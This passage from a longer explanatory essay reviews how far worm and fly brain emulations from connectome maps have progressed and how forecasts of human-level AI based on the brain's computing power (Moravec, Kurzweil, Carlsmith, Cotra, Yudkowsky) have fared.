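| What it can send back to the start | the activity of a great many neurons | one token, at most about 17 bits |
| Record of earlier steps | a few items, which fade within seconds | everything still in the text it can read |
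| Separate lines of thought | apparently one at a time | as many copies as the hardware can run |

The figure of 17 bits assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The model can also use its internal activity from earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced there. A conclusion from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only as a token. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no such restriction, so a person can develop a half-formed idea without finding words for it. Gurnee and colleagues note that a model can imitate circulating activity for as many steps as it has layers, but then it has to output a token to continue.

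A model can partly make up for this because it keeps an exact record of its earlier steps. A person who loses track halfway through a long mental calculation has to start again or work on paper, while a model can reread every line. It may therefore rely less than a brain does on keeping a thought going internally.

Engineers could give machines something closer to the brain's circulating activity if they found an efficient way to train them. Mozer and colleagues suggest first training an ordinary transformer in parallel and adding recurrent connections only later, to keep the slow, sequential part of training short.

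## What models of worm and fly brains show

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons (some recent counts give 300). Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet reproduced the whole animal in a computer. Sceptics often conclude that a human mind must be far beyond reach, since forty years weren't enough for a worm and a human brain has about 285 million times as many neurons.

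The argument that machines must wait for neuroscience is most concrete when applied to models of worm and fly brains, because anyone can check the models' progress. Worm models have improved slowly, while fly models have improved quickly, and people made some very large claims about fly models in 2026.

### Connectomes, simulations and emulations

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Then they trace every fibre through thousands of pictures. John White and his colleagues did this for the worm by hand, with coloured pens, which took 15 years. Their map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass current directly from one cell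 to another. They combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male.

Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

They also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the original's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

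Emulation is a matter of degree, so Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales, including how accurate the wiring is, how detailed each neuron is and whether connections can change with experience. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. A model that meets their minimum on every scale is only a candidate emulation, because its predictions could be wrong.

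### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome might show that one neuron contacts another at 12 synapses, but not how much current those synapses pass. Modellers usually assume that the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, so that 12 have twice the effect of 6, but nobody has measured this for most pairs of cells.

The map also doesn't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell. For flies, software predicts which chemical each neuron releases from the appearance of its synapses, and modellers infer the connection's effect from that chemical. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the prediction was wrong. A large neuron called APL normally inhibits the cells that represent smells, but the software had assigned it the wrong chemical,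 so in the model it excited them.

Timing is missing too. Signals take different times to cross different synapses, and two signals can make a cell fire if they arrive together but not if they arrive a few milliseconds apart. Each cell also has its own threshold and mix of ion channels, besides whatever its dendrites compute. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so the standard model of a spiking neuron doesn't describe them well.

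Neurons send some signals without synapses by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can spread to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes that one would not predict from the anatomy, partly because of neuropeptide signalling outside synapses.

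There is also no single correct map to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Both worms still crawl, feed and avoid danger, so many of these differences may not matter much, but nobody knows which ones matter.

### Forty years of worm models

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of the worm's crawling in 1991. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that simulated only one reflex, the response to pokes on the head. The group knew how the worm's neurons were wired but not the cells' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values for those properties that made the virtual worm react like a real one. Many other sets of values might have produced the same reaction.

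OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began with a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. He and Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience graduate student, assembled a scattered group of researchers to build a complete model that anyone could use. Their simulated worm has a soft body with muscles and can crawl. The group judges it by comparing its movements with videos of real worms and its neural activity with recordings. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm can't react to what it touches. Electrical measurements existed for only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the group used values from other species for the rest.

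David Dalrymple began a parallel project, Nemaload, to gather the missing data by stimulating living worms with light. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012. In a 2025 essay in Asterisk, a researcher working on a worm simulation blames bad timing. Electron microscopes work only on dead tissue. To measure a living neuron's electrical properties, researchers normally attached an electrode to it, which they could do for about three neurons at once. Microscopes and fluorescent proteins became good enough to show most of a worm's brain in action only in the mid-2010s.

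Two models from 2024 show what researchers can do with the newer data. BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Signals flow in both directions between the model brain and its surroundings, and the virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. When the researchers removed its synapses or gap junctions, it could no longer move forward properly.

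The researchers also compared how strongly pairs of neurons rise and fall together in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical error was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they had adjusted the model's connections to reproduce this kind of activity, the match is more a check on the fitting than a prediction. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the complete nervous system, which seems fair because the model has 45 percent of the neurons and one way of moving.

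Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead ignored the cells' biology. They pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. The researchers used the rate at which accuracy improved with more data to estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

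Real worms also learn to avoid smells they associate with harm, remember temperatures, sleep, and switch between roaming and staying put. Males leave food to look for mates. No model reproduces all of these behaviours, and as of 2025 none included neuropeptides. The sceptics' premise is therefore still true, although "nobody can simulate a worm" is too strong if reproducing its crawl towards food counts as simulating it.

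### A fly brain with one fitted number

The fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its models have made more successful predictions. In October 2024, FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a working model from a slightly earlier version of the connectome.

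Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little they added to the map. Every neuron has the same threshold, the same resting voltage and the same delay. Each one works like a textbook neuron, except that its charge slowly leaks away. The strength of a connection comes from

strength = constant × sign × number of synapses

The constant is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers found it by trial and error. Suppose it is 0.25 millivolts per synapse and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. Three excitatory neurons with 10 synapses each would add 7.5 millivolts and make it fire. If an inhibitory neuron with 4 synapses were also active, the total would fall to 6.5 millivolts and the neuron would not fire.

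The main test was feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and after a few steps the activity reached the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. They also used the model to predict which cells along the way would trigger the movement on their own, then activated those cells with light in living flies that had no sugar. Some predictions failed, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), but most were right.

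The result is impressive because nobody trained the model to feed. The researchers took the wiring and the number of synapses from the map, used other software to predict whether each connection excites or inhibits, and assigned everything else themselves. So for some short pathways from the senses to the muscles, the wiring contains most of the information that matters.

The result is also fragile. Minnick and colleagues applied Shiu's settings, unchanged, to the connectome of a different fly. Driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes a second still activated the motor neuron, but driving them at 100 or fewer did not. Water did not activate it either, although it had in Shiu's model. Shiu's model also starts with no neural activity, unlike a living brain, which is always active. When the researchers gave every neuron a little random input to imitate this background activity, the response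 to sugar fell below the level they had set for a pass.

### Training the missing values

Researchers can also set unknown properties by training the model. In 2024, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and the University of Tübingen built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown values to detect motion in videos of natural scenes, a task that matters to flies. They did not train the model to match recordings from real neurons, and according to Machine Learning for Science (2024), they had no guarantee that its neurons would behave like the fly's.

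Many of the simulated neurons behaved like the real ones. The model predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron, and Janelia says it reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments. This match is better evidence than task performance alone, because the model was trained to detect motion, not to match real cells. The model works partly because researchers had a good idea of what this circuit is for. Nobody could specify the task of most of the human cortex nearly as exactly.

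In The Transmitter, Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, calls such papers the beginning of a new field of "connectome-based brain simulation". He has long argued that structure reveals function. Evidence from flies suggests that it reveals a fair amount in circuits that are nearly the same in every animal. It may reveal less in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger role.

### Eon's embodied fly

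On 7 March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The next day the company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it wanted to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

The brain in the video was essentially Shiu's model. The body was an existing computer model in a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Eon's contribution was the link between the two, which it had not released when The Decoder reported the claim.

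Most of the doubt concerns the link between the brain model and the body. FlyWire's map stops at the neck, and the neurons that move a fly's legs are in the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. The map includes the motor neurons for the proboscis but not those for walking, so the engineers had to add something that turned signals from the brain into steps. A fly in such a system could walk quite realistically even if its brain model supplied little more than commands like "go" and "turn left".

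*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked for evidence that a video can't provide, such as evidence that Eon's fly had a working compass. In real flies, the compass is a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves round it as the fly turns. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published three days after the video, Eon Systems called the fly a work in progress and a first step. That description is reasonable, but it was not reasonable to call the fly "uploaded".

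### Maps that include the nerve cord

Two new connectomes soon covered the nerve cord as well as the brain. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first, of a female fly, in June 2026. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that many behaviours depend on local circuits near the relevant body part rather than a single command centre. In September, Janelia, Google and others published a connectome of a male's complete central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

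The male map has fewer neurons than the model Minnick and colleagues built from the female map, but more than three times as many synapses. The flies themselves are unlikely to differ that much. Most of the difference in synapses probably comes from how each team's software detects them and which ones it counts. This matters because modellers use synapse counts as the strengths of connections between neurons.

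Simulating a connectome requires rules for how its cells behave. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, added such rules to maps of the fly nerve cord and activated the neurons that carry commands down from the brain. One of these neurons, already known to make flies walk, produced the strongest rhythm in the leg neurons. The researchers then removed cells from the model until they reached a minimal circuit that could still keep the rhythm, made up of two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron. Even if the model is wrong in many details, it has reduced thousands of possibilities to one that experimenters can check.

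### An untrained connectome in a body

Minnick and colleagues built a model closer to what people had imagined Eon's fly to be. It had 172,433 neurons from the female map, used Shiu's values for everything else and involved no training. Before testing it, they wrote down what should happen in 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and the other four worked only under special conditions or gave a result that couldn't be interpreted with the model.

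The fly's emergency jump was one of the problem cases. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers it, but the map shows only 13 chemical synapses between that neuron and the one that controls the jumping muscle. In real flies, much of the signal travels through gap junctions, which the map doesn't include. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for the gap junctions, the pathway worked.

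The researchers then connected the network to a simulated fly body using two fixed rules. Odours and approaching objects set the firing of the sensory neurons, and the firing of the leg neurons moved the legs. The fly had to find odour sources behind walls.

| What controlled the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The connectome as measured | 95% |
| The same neurons with shuffled partners | 18% |
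| The connectome without its mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| A random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The first fly's leg commands, replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network is the most useful comparison. Each neuron kept the same number of connections with the same signs, and both networks used the same rules to control the body, so the difference between them must come from which neurons connect to which. The replay shows that the fly was reacting to its surroundings, not just following a lucky path.

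The rules still determined part of the virtual fly's behaviour. The second rule also based turning partly on the balance between neurons that favour approaching a smell and neurons that favour avoiding it, a link the researchers chose themselves. When they activated one of the main steering neurons on one side, the virtual fly turned away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The smell system was also too active. A smell made 68 percent of the cells that represent odours fire, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies, and the researchers had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value to fix this. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

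In November 2026 Mason McGill of Janelia presented a model that leaves fewer of these choices to the designers. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that McGill's team rebuilt a fly's body from high-resolution images, connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the right motor neurons, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. The model takes its wiring and these connections from anatomy, and machine learning supplies the unknown values, as in the earlier model of the visual system.

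When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. This second test is valuable because it checks whether those neurons cause turning. But the team presented the results at a conference and had not yet released the model, so outside researchers could not determine how much of the steering comes from the wiring and how much from the training.

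### Flies that play video games

The male connectome was free to download, and within days people were posting videos of fly brains playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not have a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. By its creator's account, the *Beat Saber* fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connection strengths in the connectome itself until it could play.

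In such cases, as Mineault says, the connectome is irrelevant. A large enough randomly wired network can also learn *Doom* if training is allowed to change it. He says nobody has uploaded a fly, though he thinks some real science may come from the videos.

A controlled experiment with a mismatched brain and body supports the same point. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. Sensors on the body sent signals to the worm's neurons. The researchers then trained an artificial network, by trial and reward, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The simulated animal walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs.

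The researchers call the result biologically meaningless. Realistic movement is therefore very weak evidence that a model works like the animal, at least if a trained network sits anywhere between the brain and the legs. An earlier virtual fly could walk, fly and steer by sight without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how its designers trained an ordinary network to copy the movements of real flies.

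### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in a 2009 talk that it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programmes, with a planned budget of about 1 billion euros. The plan was to combine what neuroscientists knew to simulate the whole brain on a supercomputer, which would help explain diseases and lead to new kinds of computer.

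Many neuroscientists thought this was unrealistic from the start. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the next year. The project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. Researchers still use its detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired chips, and shared platform for data and models, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

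The main obstacle was a lack of data. In 2015 Markram's group published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, with roughly 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped those synapses, so an algorithm placed them according to statistical rules. Such a model can help researchers study how a typical piece of cortex behaves, but a larger one would have needed even more guesses.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics chip can now simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and that large clusters have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. But people had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 neurons in the best sample of human cortex, a piece of about one cubic millimetre. Running 86 billion model neurons with invented connections therefore shows that the computer is large enough, but reveals very little about brains.

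At $100 per neuron, mapping a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, and that estimate is optimistic because human neurons are much larger than a young fish's and harder to trace. Recording the brain in action is even harder because light microscopes can image less than a millimetre into living tissue. Nobody has recorded even 90 percent of a worm's neurons at once.

### What the worm argument proves

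The failure so far to copy a worm's brain is strong evidence that copying a human brain is far off. Worms are transparent, cheap and nearly identical, and researchers can breed as many as they like, switch individual neurons on and off, and slice up the animals afterwards. They can do almost none of this with people. A method that has not worked on worms is very unlikely to work soon on human brains, which are harder to study in all these ways.

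This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, few people have tried to build these models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and people with other jobs did much of the work on OpenWorm. Second, the number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty. Fly models have about 500 times as many neurons as worm models but predict more, because the simple spiking neuron suits flies better and biologists have better tests for them. The factor of 285 million at the start of this section is therefore a poor guide to how much harder a human brain would be to emulate, and for the same reason a perfect worm model would not mean that a human one was close.

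The slow progress in modelling the worm is weak evidence about whether intelligence can be built without copying a brain. Training a language model does not require a model of a worm at any stage. During the decade in which OpenWorm made little progress, machines went from labelling photographs to solving research-level problems in mathematics.

The digital sphinx explains neither the worm nor the fly, so a biologist would consider it a failure. An engineer who only wanted something that walks like a fly would consider it a success, because training made up for a brain whose details were wrong. The worm argument doesn't distinguish between explaining an animal and reproducing its behavior.

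### Whether a basic principle is missing

Researchers know how the worm's 302 neurons are wired but can't predict what they will do, which gives sceptics a better argument than the worm's small size. Researchers may have misunderstood what neurons do, as well as lacking measurements. If neural computation depends on an undiscovered principle, artificial networks may lack it too, because they grew out of the textbook account of neurons. Their successes so far might then come from the kinds of thinking that don't need it.

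Randi's measurements give this reply some support. Biologists had mapped the worm's wiring decades before they found out how often signals don't follow it. Neuropeptides can also change what a circuit does for hours at a time, and ordinary artificial networks have no exact equivalent.

Researchers have explained the failures they have traced without any new principle. The jump pathway in the fly failed because the map lacked gap junctions, which biologists have understood since the 1950s. The smell cells fired too often because one class of synapse was too strong and software had given one neuron the wrong sign. Biologists also know how to measure most of the worm's missing values but have not measured them yet. A lack of data is therefore still the simplest explanation for the stalled models.

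As with other gaps in neuroscience, a new principle would delay engineers only if some ability that machines lack depended on it. Byrnes's argument that a worm's quirks may be harder to explain than human intelligence is a reason to doubt that any does. The principle might explain how a worm survives a cold night, for example, and have nothing to do with reasoning. For now, the reply justifies studying worms further but gives little reason to expect machines to stop improving.

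### What a convincing worm emulation would have to predict

A better worm model could help settle this if its designers could not tune it to the test. Under a sensible standard proposed in the Asterisk essay, a virtual worm on a virtual plate would have to do what a real worm does from the same starting point, respond the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and keep behaving like a worm rather than becoming less like one as errors build up.

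The designers would first have to fix every value in the model. Another laboratory would then choose experiments that the designers had not seen. It might destroy one neuron with a laser and test whether the worm can still back away from a touch on the nose. It might block the release of neuropeptides and measure how long the worm goes on searching for food, or pair a smell with harm and measure how soon the worm avoids it. For each experiment, the model would have to predict what the animal does and which of its neurons become active.

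Real worms differ, so a model can't be expected to match one perfectly. A fair requirement is that the model differ from a real worm no more than two real worms differ from each other. Shuffling the model's wiring should also make it perform worse, as it did for the fly model of Minnick and colleagues. A model that walks just as well with shuffled wiring fails this test, even if its movement looks lifelike.

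Collecting the data would take a large but feasible effort. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to require thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those measurements passed the test, a shortage of data would seem to explain the failures of the last forty years. If the model failed even with complete measurements, people who suspect a missing principle would have their first strong evidence.

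## What gaps in understanding imply for forecasts

Since the 1980s, people have tried to predict when machines will match the human brain without first explaining how the brain works. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, then extend the trend in computing power to find when machines will reach the same number. This method avoids most of the open questions in neuroscience, but a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and the number of operations is no guide to writing one.

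### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec made one of the best-known forecasts of this kind in *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, which researchers understand better than most of the nervous system. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

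The brain is much larger than the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10,000 and got 10¹³ operations per second. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), Moravec expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level machines by about 2010.

Kurzweil counted connections instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶

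In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would be that fast in 2023.

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast enough computer would still need a program. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that Moravec considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI", which implies that good programs would follow once researchers had fast enough machines. Kurzweil, who devoted a chapter of a 2005 book to software, expected better brain scans to reveal the brain's methods, which engineers could copy.

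### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

In an August 2010 talk, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be simple enough for engineers to work out, because the genome is small. Its roughly 3 billion letters take up about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes, about half of them for the brain. At 25 bytes a line, that half is equivalent to a million lines of code.

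The biologist P. Z. Myers replied on his blog, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, that the genome is not a plan of the brain. Genes specify proteins, and a brain forms as billions of cells divide, move and signal to each other in particular surroundings. Deriving a brain from the genome would require predicting all of this. In 2010 biologists could not even predict how most proteins fold, and faster computers would not supply the missing understanding.

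Kurzweil answered that Myers was relying on press reports of the talk. He said he had predicted success in two decades, not one, and had never proposed to build a brain by simulating the genome. He said the genome's size only limits how much design information a brain starts with, and that researchers would find the design by studying the brain itself.

Kurzweil's point about information is sound, and it resembles Byrnes's reason for expecting a simple learning rule. But it can't support a predicted date, because, as Myers rightly argued, a short description can be very hard to find. Myers's argument is weaker if he meant that engineers must follow the path from genes to brain, since they might reach the same abilities by another route. They did so with his own example, protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a trained neural network, predicted the shapes of most single proteins very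 accurately, although nobody had a full theory of how they fold. No model comes close to predicting the later steps, from proteins to a working brain.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

Carlsmith made a much more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods, which he summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. He counted floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

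| Method | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from networks that recognise images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Compare how fast brains and supercomputers move information | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Find the most that 20 watts could pay for in an ideal computer | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |

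He gave most weight to the first method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on his figures each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second in total. A simple model needs about one operation for each arrival, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, and that slower kinds of signalling would add little.

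The second method starts with a network that uses about 10⁹ operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰. Carlsmith then supposed that matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and that the brain devotes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its capacity to the task:

10¹⁰ × 100 × 1,000 = 10¹⁵

10¹⁰ × 100 × 10,000 = 10¹⁶

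He called these inputs "very made-up", and they are the middle case of a wide range. The result is still a useful check, because a completely different calculation gave an answer within the range of the first.

The last method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary computer operation erases at least one bit, so an ideal computer running on the same power could do no more than that many operations a second. This is not a strict limit on the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work through operations of this kind.

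Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Dettmers estimated 10²¹, which is also roughly what the whole brain would need if every neuron required a network like the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained.

Carlsmith compared his question to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. He also stressed that his estimate doesn't predict when anyone will find the right program. In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them could have reached his best guess of 10¹⁵ for $100,000, if we ignore memory and the connections between chips. Nobody had a program that would have made those ten chips think like a person. If his best guess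 is right, computing power was no longer the obstacle to running a human-level machine, although training one might take far more.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Training a network costs much more than using it afterwards, because training means running it an enormous number of times. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that cost, and when somebody could afford it, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent, so that the economy doubled within four years.

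Cotra first assumed that the system would use about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thinking. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the limits of the network designs of 2020. Existing networks do a fairly predictable number of operations per weight, and from this she estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then calculated the cost of training:

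training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations per second of thinking, and *P* is the number of weights. *K* and *α* describe how the number of training examples needed grows with the size of the network. *H* is the "effective horizon", which is how long the system must work before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. That might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for running a company.

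Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on the value of *H*. Even the lower figure would take 32 million years at 10¹⁶ operations a second.

These calculations supplied three of Cotra's six "anchors", for short, medium and long horizons. Epoch AI lists the others, which include the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 and the computation in the evolution of nervous systems. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lifetime anchor is only about 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times what it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Cotra thought that was much too low and adjusted it upwards. The evolutionary anchor is more than 10⁴⁰ operations.

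She combined the anchors into a weighted average and projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve. This gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

In this model, Cotra assumed that training a large enough network for long enough, with something like the methods of 2020, would find the algorithm without researchers having to understand it first. She assigned a 10 percent probability to all six anchors being much too low. Her answer is better than Moravec's because it estimates how much computation it would take to find the program, but no amount would be enough if the method can't find it.

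### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that all these forecasts use the wrong number. How much computing power a human-level machine needs depends on how much its builders know. Better algorithms lower the requirement, and nobody can predict how knowledge will grow or how much hardware each level of knowledge would require. The brain is one data point, showing how much computing power evolution needed with its own methods.

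Yudkowsky compared computing power with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level machines for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people take forecasts based on computing power seriously only because they understand this difference less well.

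Yudkowsky considered it obvious that a skilled designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. One of his reasons was that a fast serial processor can imitate many slow parallel units, but the reverse isn't generally true. Building a spreadsheet from parts that ran at 100 steps a second might take a billion of them, and that number would be a very poor measure of how much computation a spreadsheet needs.

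He also cited an old joke, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always expect human-level machines in about 30 years. Cotra's 2020 report had a median forecast close to 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model. In *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*, he defended it as a way to set rough limits. Cotra's own report similarly notes that someone may find a cheaper method before anyone can afford the one she describes, so her date is closer to a latest plausible date than to a prediction of how the work will happen. Karnofsky also thought that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades, so he gave little weight to the joke about it.

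Yudkowsky had already objected that this works only if the expensive route leads to human-level machines, which he doubted. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Language models have since improved far more than that, but developers also added new kinds of training and written reasoning, so his claim about size alone remains untested. The evidence so far seems to support Karnofsky's assumption more than Yudkowsky's doubt.

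### How Cotra's forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited Cotra's model and found that she had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, which is impressive for a forecast made before the data centre boom. Her serious mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year. Later figures from Epoch AI show that their efficiency tripled each year.

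Cotra's main evidence was a study of one image-recognition task. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell 44-fold, an improvement of about 70 percent a year. Cotra assumed a lower rate because she expected progress on a narrow test to be faster than progress towards transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Algorithms turned out to improve faster on hard, new tasks than on easy, old ones.

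Computing power and better algorithms multiply each other, so the error had a large effect. Cotra's assumptions implied that the two together would grow about 3.6 times a year, but they grew 10.7 times. A simple calculation shows what that does to a date. If the gap between GPT-3 and a human-level machine were a factor of 10¹², closing it would take

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

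In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky had objected to this part of the model. He pointed out that if algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, the methods of 2006 with about 50 times as much computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021, which he found absurd. He was right that growing knowledge would matter more than she assumed. But that growth was fairly steady and measurable, while he had expected a new approach that no trend would capture. Alexander argues that no such change had happened by 2026.

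None of this shows that 2030 is correct, because the new figures establish the rate of growth but not how much progress is still needed. Cotra's date of 2052 hasn't been shown to be wrong either, since machines could match people at intellectual work some years before the world economy grew by 20 percent a year.

### An illustrative calculation

A gap in understanding should affect a forecast only to the extent that the missing knowledge is likely to be necessary for the predicted outcome. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

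Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that human-level intelligence requires some function of the brain that nobody can explain. If it does, the chance of human-level machines by a certain date is 10 percent, since engineers might stumble on the function or neuroscientists might explain it in time. If it doesn't, the chance is 60 percent. The total is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45

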